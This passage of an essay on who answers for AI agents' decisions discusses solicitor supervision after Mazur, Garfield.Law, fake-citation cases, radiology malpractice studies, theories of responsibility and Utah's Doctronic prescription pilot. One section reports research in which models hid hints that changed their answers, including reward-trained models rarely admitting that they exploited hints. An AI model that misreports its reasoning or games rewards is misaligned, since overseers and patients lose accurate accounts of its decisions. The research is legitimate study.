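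This holds only if the solicitor keeps responsibility and provides proper direction, supervision and control. Miller and Nelson (2026), who quote the judgment at length in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, acted for CILEX, the legal executives' professional body, which brought and won the appeal. In some circumstances the solicitor must approve a step before the paralegal takes it. In routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of files may be enough. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, at first argued that unauthorised staff could never take such steps without an authorised person's approval. It abandoned this position during the appeal, and the court held that the Act did not require as much prior approval as the Law Society and the regulator still wanted.

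The court left the details to regulators, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced new guidance in *SRA updates supervision guidance to aid litigation work* (2026) that June. Supervisors who check only a sample must include work that the supervisee did not ask them to look at. They must be able to show that they directed the progress of any case, though they can direct it through a standard process that sends unusual problems up to them. In one of the guidance's fictional examples, six paralegals advise clients on new leases from a template. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template. The supervising partner never samples the work, so she fails to notice for more than five years, and the firm pays a £15,000 fine.

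In another example, a solicitor with three years' experience asks how to supervise an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience. The Solicitors Regulation Authority answers that the solicitor remains responsible and cannot pass that responsibility to the colleague. This is close to premise 4, applied to people. The colleague may well make better decisions than the solicitor, but that does not make the colleague accountable for them.

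The guidance also supports premise 5. The regulator will consider acting against unauthorised people who in practice make substantive decisions about a case or determine its strategy. A solicitor can therefore delegate every task in a case, but a solicitor who also leaves its direction to the paralegal is no longer carrying on the case.

All the delegates in *Mazur* were people, so whether it covers software has to be inferred. A solicitor who samples a paralegal's files relies partly on the paralegal to notice anything odd in the others, and the guidance tells supervisees to raise problems early and admit when they need help. If a client complains about a file the solicitor never opened, she can ask the paralegal to explain his decisions. The paralegal also has reason to stay within his instructions, since he may commit a crime if he takes over the case. A court would have to decide how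 far an AI agent could provide these safeguards, and whether sampling would be enough without them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority already requires "appropriate human review" of AI output and an authorised person with ultimate responsibility, but it does not specify how many documents that person must read.

### Garfield.Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority had already authorised a firm built around software, Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover small debts. The regulator announced the decision in May 2025 in *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*. According to an article published by the Law Society of Scotland, the system checks whether a claim is legally sound and in time, writes to the debtor, drafts the claim form, responds to any defence and prepares the papers for trial. A polite reminder cost £2 and a formal letter before action £7.50.

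The licence belongs to the firm rather than the software, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Before granting the licence, the regulator also checked that the system cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and that it takes no step without the client's approval.

Garfield.Law remains in business. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates its licence to 14 March 2025 and lists its co-founder, the solicitor Philip Young, as head of legal practice. Legal Futures reports in *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* that users have started more than 600 claims. One user, a freelance consultant, recovered £7,000 in fees after a three-hour hearing in May 2026. Garfield prepared the papers, and a human barrister argued the case.

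The firm is weaker evidence than it looks that a person can answer for an AI agent's decisions. When the High Court's ruling in *Mazur* raised doubts about his business, Young replied that software is not a person under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a solicitor checks each document before it goes out, as Legal Futures reported in *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. That solicitor was then Young himself. Someone who has read and approved a document has his own reasons for sending it, so even a strict defender of premise 5 could accept his answers.

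The case will be harder if the system produces more than its solicitors can read. Young said he would hire more solicitors and add automated checks. After the appeal in *Mazur*, he might argue that reading a sample is enough.

For a television documentary, a trainee solicitor and Garfield each prepared a claim for a builder. The trainee took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 including tax, and Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information, so the example also does not show what happens when a machine does legal work better than a person.

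### Lawyers who did not check

In 2025, an English judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, found five non-existent cases in a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. The claimant's solicitors had called them "minor citation errors". As the New Law Journal reported in *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), he could not establish that AI had invented the cases, but he still held the lawyers responsible. He referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, which are legal costs that lawyers must bear because of their own conduct.

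The High Court then heard this case alongside another in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), using its power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it. In the second case, a solicitor had relied, without checking, on legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court treated the failure to check as the solicitor's own. According to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court did not start contempt proceedings against the lawyers. It said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when they use AI, and that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

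The American Bar Association took a similar position in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and applies existing rules, such as those on competence, confidentiality and supervision, to generative AI. A lawyer need not become an expert on the technology but must understand what a tool can and cannot do. How much of its output she must verify depends on the tool and the task, but she remains fully responsible for the work however much she checks.

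But fabricated citations are an easy case, because anyone with access to a law library can find out in minutes whether a judgment exists. The lawyers in *Ayinde* could have controlled the outcome and did not. Their cases are little help in judging the responsibility of someone who checked an AI agent's work as carefully as possible and still could not have seen that it was wrong.

### Responsible charge

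Engineers come closer than solicitors to accepting premise 5. In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal a design only if she had "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this as active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them, and reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she had no part in developing them.

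In 2024, the society's ethics board applied this to AI in Case 24-2, a hypothetical about an environmental engineer. The engineer uses one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and another to produce design documents for water infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but gives the designs only a cursory look before sealing them. The client then discovers misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to AI-assisted design as such. It found fault because the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. (It also criticised the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into a public tool.)

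The engineer could answer for the drawings, and the client knew whom to blame because the engineer's seal was on them. The board objected that the engineer had taken on responsibility without being involved enough to justify it. This is the idea behind premise 5, and especially behind the word "properly" in it. But responsible charge also allows other people to make engineering decisions under an engineer's direction, so even the strictest of these professions does not require the person who answers for a decision to have made it.

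### What a more accurate machine changes

Greater accuracy does change what professionals have to do, most simply by reducing how much work they must check. The Solicitors Regulation Authority expects a supervisor to check a larger share of a trainee's work than of work by someone who has long done it well. If the same approach applied to software, a reliable agent would need fewer checks than an unreliable one.

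Accuracy could also change the standard of care. One American precedent is the *T. J. Hooper* case, in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but an appeal court held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

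In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau similarly argue that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. In the hospital where doctors wrongly discharge 300 patients in 10,000 and the improved agent wrongly discharges ten, a doctor who overruled the agent on a hunch might then be negligent. The patient would still sue her, but she would have to explain why she had departed from a system with a much better record, rather than whether she had read the blood test correctly.

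The same development could leave some patients worse off in court. If a doctor follows the agent and it makes one of its ten mistakes, she has probably done what a competent doctor should and so met the standard of care. The patient can still ask her to explain what happened, but he may get no compensation from her. The agent's accuracy would leave the doctor responsible but narrow what the law makes her pay for.

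Froomkin and colleagues fear that legal pressure will lead doctors to leave diagnosis entirely to machines. Later systems would then learn mostly from other machines' diagnoses, and doctors might become unable to audit them. To prevent this, they recommend changing the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. Their argument for human involvement is instrumental, since it rests on the long-term quality of diagnosis.

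Experiments suggest that the pressure already exists. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, had five versions of each story. They varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system, whether it had spotted the problem, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the main figures:

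| | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% found the radiologist liable | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both cases, but participants were much harsher when AI had detected what the radiologist missed. Bernstein told Brown University, for its *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. AZmed has a commercial interest in the subject, but Penn State describes the same pattern in its account of the team's research.

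In a 2026 follow-up, the AI system again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Radiology Business reports in *Medical malpractice and AI* that 75% of participants found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it twice. The mistake was the same in both cases, so participants were apparently judging how much work the radiologist put into the decision. That fits the engineers' idea of responsible charge fairly well.

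The participants read short stories online, whereas a real jury hears days of evidence, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real outcomes. Juries also do not decide such cases everywhere. Some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The figures concern only the radiologist, so they do not show how people would divide the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the software company. They do suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should agree with the machine, but a doctor who always agrees with it is not really supervising it.

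### How much of premise 5 survives

The rules of the professions clearly support the answerable-party requirement. None of the rules described here lets a professional escape responsibility by delegating work to a contractor, a paralegal or a program, even if the delegate does the work better than the professional would.

How far solicitors and engineers support premise 5 depends on what counts as control. They do not think that signing a document is enough, and they discipline people who take responsibility for work they had no real part in, so they partly agree with the premise. But they accept that someone can control a decision by setting the rules for it, watching how others apply them and handling unusual cases personally. If control includes this, premise 5 is plausible but does not lead to the human-decision requirement.

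Suppose the head of the emergency department adopts a rule that patients go home if two blood tests and a heart tracing are normal. An AI agent applies the rule, refers doubtful cases to a doctor and discharges everyone else, and the head of the department reviews a random sample each week. When the man with chest pain asks why he was sent home, she can tell him that his results met her rule and explain why she thought the rule was safe. These are her own reasons, and they concern his case, although she never saw him. If the agent had weighed hundreds of measurements in a way she could not describe, she could tell him why she trusted it but not why it sent him home, whereas a solicitor who had delegated a decision to a paralegal would ask the paralegal for the reasons.

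## Whether an AI agent could answer for its own decisions

When a client asks why a paralegal settled a claim, the solicitor can ask the paralegal. A hospital could likewise ask its AI agent to explain a decision. Many agents run on language models, which produce a fluent answer to almost any question, and a patient who got a good enough answer from the agent might not need one from anybody else. Under premises 2 and 3, the agent's answer could not be enough, because accountability requires certain capacities and a certain standing, and AI agents have neither.

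A doctor answering to a tribunal for discharging a patient draws on several capacities. She can give her own reasons, she understands what she owed the patient, she can change how she works if the tribunal criticises her, and she has a career to lose. An AI agent might have some of these capacities without the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

### Stated reasons and real causes

Suppose the agent explains that it sent the man with chest pain home because his blood tests were normal. The tests may well have been normal, and normal results would be a sensible reason to discharge someone. But something else could have caused the decision, such as a note in his file that a consultant expected him to leave that evening. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually caused the output.

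A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is hard to check for faithfulness when nobody knows what caused the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore introduced a known cause in their 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models that learned in training to exploit such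 hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, which Young attributes partly to blunter hints and a more generous definition of a mention. Two ways of marking the same answers gave different averages, 69.7% and 82.6%. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

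A hospital that gave the patient only the agent's final answer would risk leaving out part of the account. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared each chain of thought with the final answer that a user would see. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the chain but not in the answer. In 11.8% of the cases, the chain of thought would not have helped either. Searching for words is a crude method, since a word like "source" can turn up by chance.

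*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is partly fair, since no doctor lists everything that influenced her decision. But a patient who asks why he was sent home wants to know what changed the decision, and in these experiments the omitted hint changed the model's answer.

There is also more favourable evidence from newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether each patient had heart disease. Another model then predicted what the first would answer about a similar patient. It did this once knowing only the first model's answer, and once having also read its explanation. If the explanation gives the real criteria, the predictions should improve. The researchers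 divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% of the time with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than a different model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks.

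However, Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Even if most explanations are helpful, the patient with chest pain still cannot tell whether his own is one of the misleading ones.

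Another way to test a stated reason is to remove it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small models to choose between options such as films and to name something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. He then added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of tests, adding the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the effect did not reappear reliably with other models or with more options. About a third of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained what the model had called missing.

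### Looking inside the model

Engineers can check a model's stated reasons by examining and altering its internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers suspected that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, but finding such steps takes a lot of human work for every question.

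A method that requires fewer resources has one copy of a model describe an internal state in English and a second copy reconstruct the state from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right state. The description could do that without explaining what the state does, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

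Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used internal states to find out when a model settles on its answer. On easy questions, they could often read the final answer there long before the chain of thought revealed it, while on hard questions the written reasoning seemed to be genuine. An agent that discharges patients would mostly handle routine cases, where its written reasoning might tell the patient least. (A doctor may also know within seconds that a patient can go home and work out her reasons as she writes the notes.)

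Researchers have not settled whether models have privileged access to their own states. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In a restricted experiment, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models could learn to report their preferences accurately when trained only to make decisions. None of these findings suggests a permanent barrier. Models' explanations of themselves are unreliable at present, but researchers have some idea of how to improve them.

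### People who misreport their reasons

People cannot reliably report their own reasons either. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right, but did not mention its position when they explained their choices.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people for their opinions on moral questions and used a trick questionnaire to reverse two of their answers. In the discussion that followed, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one reversal. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

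Few people would be answerable for their decisions if that required a complete and correct report of what caused them. Institutions have never relied on such reports. The computer scientist Bryson points out in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that auditors look for records, and sometimes witnesses, showing that a company's employees followed the right procedures, and do not examine the employees' synapses. A tribunal would likewise compare the doctor's story with her notes and the times of the blood tests.

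On Smith's account of answerability, the doctor can still consider whether the reason she gave justifies the discharge, and then stand by it or admit that it was a bad one. Hall's participants show that people can do this badly, but assessing a reason is a different skill from tracing the causes of one's own behaviour. So the evidence on faithfulness cannot establish premise 3 by itself. It gives the hospital good grounds to check the agent's account before accepting it, but the hospital has similar grounds to check a doctor's.

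### Understanding a moral demand

The philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's feelings about how others treat them. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, he observed that someone who treads on another person's hand may cause as much pain by accident as out of contempt, but only the contempt deserves resentment. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings reactive attitudes. They are responses to other people's good or ill will, and they express a demand for a reasonable degree of regard.

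Strawson distinguished two kinds of excuse. "She didn't know" makes it inappropriate to resent a doctor for one mistake, but a patient could still resent her for others. "He's only a child" suggests that the demand for goodwill does not fully apply to him. People then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Masley takes this attitude to computers. He imagines a manager who rewires Martha's brain when she gives wrong answers. This is evil because the manager takes the same attitude to a woman who would have understood a complaint.

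A patient can resent a doctor who sends him home because she wants to finish her shift. If an AI agent sends him home because it gives too much weight to the number of free beds, he may be just as angry. But people also get angry at printers, so his anger does not show that the agent bore him ill will. Strawson's account applies only if the agent can recognise the demand behind the anger.

Carissa Véliz argues that no existing algorithm can answer for its own decisions. Her 2021 article *Moral zombies* adapts a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. A moral zombie would behave like a moral agent without feeling anything, and Véliz considers algorithms a functional version of one. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. A system without feelings can hold a list of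 values with a number beside each, but nothing matters to it, so it cannot act for moral reasons. On this view, an algorithm can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

The argument explains why a fluent apology from the agent might not move the patient. But it is less clear how much experience moral understanding requires. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to inflict it. Véliz could reply that they can reason from other kinds of suffering they have known, whereas an algorithm has no experience to reason from. That seems a good reply if a system without experience can only manipulate words about harm, but someone who thinks that understanding consists in what a system can do will not accept that premise.

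Christian List offers the main alternative in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and courts pursue goals and act on information, and people hold them responsible although, in List's view, they have no consciousness of their own. For this to be reasonable, he argues, an agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgements, have the information it needs to judge, and control what it chooses. None of these conditions explicitly requires feelings. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could meet them, although he doesn't claim that many existing systems do.

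The comparison depends on groups having judgements that are not just those of their members. List's earlier work with Philip Pettit relied on cases like that of three doctors deciding whether to discharge a patient. Their rule is to discharge him only if his blood tests and heart tracing are both normal.

| | Blood tests normal? | Tracing normal? | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
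| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the doctors vote on each finding and then apply the rule, the committee discharges the patient even though two of the three would have kept him in the hospital. The decision belongs to the committee in a way that it does not belong to most of its members.

A follower of Véliz can accept all this and still resist the conclusion, because the committee may get its moral understanding from its doctors, who each know what a heart attack would mean for the patient. An AI agent has no members who could supply that understanding. List's argument shows that people can hold an agent responsible even if the agent as a whole is not conscious, but it does not show that they could do so if nothing inside the agent were conscious.

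### Changing in response to criticism

A doctor who accepts the tribunal's criticism should treat the next patient differently. A language model can also respond to criticism with a thoughtful admission, but the admission may be a poor guide to what the model does next. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each to an author aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest author had written in a formal, cautious style, and several models usually took him for an adult. Lee then told the models the truth and asked what had misled them.

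One model acknowledged its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. It was also the most confident of the six models and the least accurate when it saw the answers without any context, matching only 23% correctly. Each session started afresh, so the experiment did not test whether the models could learn from one session to the next. It does show that a model can admit a fault perceptively without having good judgement. However, the study used only three texts on a single topic, and two of the models did improve when instructed to remember that writers adapt to their audience.

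An agent could keep a memory of the tribunal's criticism and consult it before each discharge, or its developer could retrain it. Either would be enough for the next patient if it worked, but the difference matters for premise 2. A doctor who changes her practice in response to criticism does so because she judges it to be right. When engineers retrain an agent, they make that judgement, and the agent's behaviour changes whether or not it "accepts" the criticism. An agent that consults a memory comes closer to changing by its own judgement, especially if it can also reject criticism that it has good reason to think mistaken.

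### Having something to lose

Robert Sparrow made punishment central to the question in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered, and thought that none of the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible. He rejected the machine because holding someone responsible implies that it would make sense to punish or reward them. People could damage the machine or switch it off, but Sparrow held that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer from it.

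He also saw a problem with building a machine that could suffer. Part of the appeal of sending robots to war is that nobody minds losing them, but if a robot could suffer as a person does, its owners would have to care about losing it. A hospital would face the same problem if it made its agent able to suffer so that patients could punish it.

Companies are again a difficult case for this view, because courts fine them even though a company feels nothing. People such as shareholders and managers can feel the effects of a fine, but courts impose fines without checking whether any of them suffers, and a company may change its conduct simply because its procedures are designed to avoid fines. An AI agent could work in the same way if it needed money to pursue its goals and took the risk of losing it into account. Whether a fine would then be a punishment or just a price depends on whether punishment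 is meant to deter, which requires only that the agent respond, or to exact retribution, which on Sparrow's view requires someone to suffer.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use a less demanding definition of accountability, which they separate from responsibility. An artificial agent is accountable, in their sense, if it is the source of a morally good or bad action. It doesn't need a mind for this, though it would need one to be responsible and so appropriately praised or blamed. They compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives but aren't morally responsible for doing so because to the dogs it is a game. When an artificial agent does harm, Floridi and Sanders propose to modify, disconnect or delete it.

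This distinction is useful, but Floridi and Sanders's "accountability" is much weaker than the relationship Bovens describes. The hospital's agent is accountable in their sense if it was the source of the wrongful discharge and someone could correct it. It doesn't owe the patient an explanation, and he has no opportunity to question it. Premise 3 is false in this sense of "accountable", but its defenders don't deny that people can correct an AI agent.

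### Who answers in "accountable AI"

The phrase "accountable AI" often leaves unclear who does the answering. Kun's chapter describes much the same steps as Bovens (a request for information, discussion, and a sanction) and adds that a sanction should lead to an update of the system. The chapter's diagram puts the response to the forum on the AI's side, but Kun also writes of a "responsible party" who answers questions about the system.

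The chapter's example of accountable AI done well is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. The company promised to follow the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's hiring rate as a sign of harm if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. For instance, if employers hired half of the men who applied, they would have to hire at least 40% of the women. Outside researchers checked whether the company tested for this correctly and whether anyone could corrupt the test by accident or on purpose.

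The software did not answer for anything during the audit. Employees of pymetrics, the company that developed it, gave the researchers the information they requested and helped with the code. Kun notes that the audit skipped the discussion of the findings. The only sanction was publication, which could have hurt the company's reputation. Pymetrics had 30 days to deal with any bad results first, and its engineers would have made any update. Since pymetrics passed, this was a reasonable way to hold a developer to account, but "accountable AI" here means that the company was accountable.

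An AI agent could probably contribute most in the steps where the audit used employees. It could respond to a request at any hour and discuss a case for as long as the patient liked. But discussing a case with current models has risks. In Young's experiments, a professor's supposed opinion was one of the hints most likely to change a model's answer. If a tribunal suggested that the agent had overlooked the second blood test, the agent might agree because the tribunal had suggested it. At least for now, somebody with power over the agent has to impose the sanction and make the update.

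Kun also describes what happens when no responsible party can respond. The school district in Houston used a company's secret algorithm to evaluate teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm produced the scores. About a decade after the district introduced the algorithm, the teachers won in court and the district stopped using it. Either an algorithm that provided explanations for its scores or a company required to explain them would have helped the teachers.

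### An agent with aims, a memory and money

Suppose engineers remove every practical obstacle. They build the hospital an agent that keeps the same aims for years and remembers all its patients. Its explanations pass every test that researchers can devise, including changes to its internal states. The agent also has £5 million, which pays for the computers it runs on and for any compensation it owes. (A program could own this money only if the law treated it as a person or found some substitute.)

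The man with chest pain asks this agent why it sent him home. It tells him it gave his second blood test too little weight because earlier patients with similar results had come to no harm. Engineers confirm that this was the cause. The tribunal finds the decision careless, and the agent disputes one of the findings before agreeing that it was careless. It changes its rule, contacts other patients it may have misjudged, and pays the man £200,000 it would otherwise have spent treating more patients.

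The agent seems to meet Bovens's definition, since it has explained itself, taken questions and faced consequences. List could count it as a responsible agent if it really judges its conduct by moral reasons. Véliz and Sparrow could say that the hospital has built a perfect imitation of an accountable doctor that still lacks what matters most, because the agent does not know what the heart attack was like and does not suffer from losing the money.

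The IBM sheet's claim that a computer can "never" be held accountable therefore depends on the assumptions that accountability requires consciousness and that no computer could ever be conscious. List denies the first, and an argument like Véliz's does not establish the second, even if she is right about what moral understanding requires. Both assumptions are disputed, and better engineering would not settle either.

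Goetze's more modest claim about existing systems does not depend on consciousness. Current agents give unreliable accounts of their decisions, often retain nothing from one case to the next, and have no assets of their own to lose. Engineers and legislators could change this, although some of the changes may be unwise. A rule based on these facts should therefore be open to review.

None of these obstacles concerns accuracy in the sense of premise 4. An agent can diagnose patients correctly and misreport how it does so, or make many mistakes and explain each one faithfully. The hospital's improved agent wrongly discharges only ten patients in 10,000 but may be unable to answer for any of those mistakes. If List is right, the agent with £5 million could answer for all of its mistakes even if it wrongly discharged 300 patients in 10,000, as the doctors do.

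Even if an agent were fully capable of answering for its decisions, that would not settle who ought to answer for them. Bryson argues that responsibility "is not a fact of nature" and that no discovery in biology or computer science marks the point where human responsibility should end. The hospital chose the agent and profits from it, so a society could reasonably hold the hospital to account as well as the agent, or instead of it. Premise 2 mentions standing as well as capacities because people have to decide whose answers will count.

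The hospital would also have to give up some control over its agent for the agent to answer for itself. If the hospital's engineers can rewrite the agent's aims overnight, its response to the tribunal lasts only as long as they allow, and it would be odd to blame the agent for aims that someone else can change at will. But Masley's case for computers depended on owners who could monitor them, switch them off and repair them. A hospital that gave up those powers would lose much of what made the agent safer than a doctor.

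## Licences, insurance and legal personhood for AI systems

An AI agent that could answer for its own decisions would be hard to build, and its owner might have to give up control of it. Other people and institutions could instead supply what an agent lacks. A doctor could answer for its decisions with her licence, an insurer could cover its mistakes, and a legislature could let it own money and appear in court. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing parts of this approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

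### The Doctronic pilot

A patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure needs a prescriber's approval each time his prescription runs out. In Utah he can now request a renewal from an AI system run by Doctronic, a health technology company. He proves his identity, photographs the label on his old bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system looks up his prescription records through Surescripts, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

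State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI Office) granted the waiver. It can set a rule aside for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The terms are in the AI Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state later removed two, flecainide and butalbital, which leaves 190, though some news reports give 191.

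Under the signed agreement, a doctor had to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would check 5% to 10% each month. The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each group of drugs now leaves that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval.

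Doctronic's best-known figure, 99.2%, comes from a study co-written by both of its founders, which the company cited in its proposal to the state. The study compared the system with clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care consultations, none of which were prescription renewals. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of them, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a case in which the system and the clinician made the same mistake would count as a match.

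The pilot's own figures are lower. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the others were too cautious. Overall, they agreed with the system in about 85% of cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare notes in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has started an independent review.

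The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, since the dose may need changing or the drug may have stopped working. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, urging it to push for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

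According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office about three months into the pilot. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing required a new decision from the Office. On 4 November 2026, HealthDay reported in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* that Utah had kept the programme, but did not mention a formal extension or a move to the second phase.

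### Who answers for a renewal

Suppose the system renews a woman's prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner. Her kidneys have been getting worse and her own doctor was about to lower the dose, but Surescripts does not hold her test results, so the system never sees them. She goes to hospital with internal bleeding. The AI Office recognised this kind of risk in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which proposed extra screening questions, regular visits to a doctor and up-to-date laboratory results for patients on blood thinners. If the safeguards failed, the people who answered to her would depend on how far the pilot had progressed:

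| | While a doctor approves every renewal | Once doctors check only a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The doctor who approved it | Doctronic, from its records |
| Who takes questions | That doctor and the company | The company |
| Who pays | Doctronic, its insurer or the doctor | Doctronic, its insurer or the named doctor |
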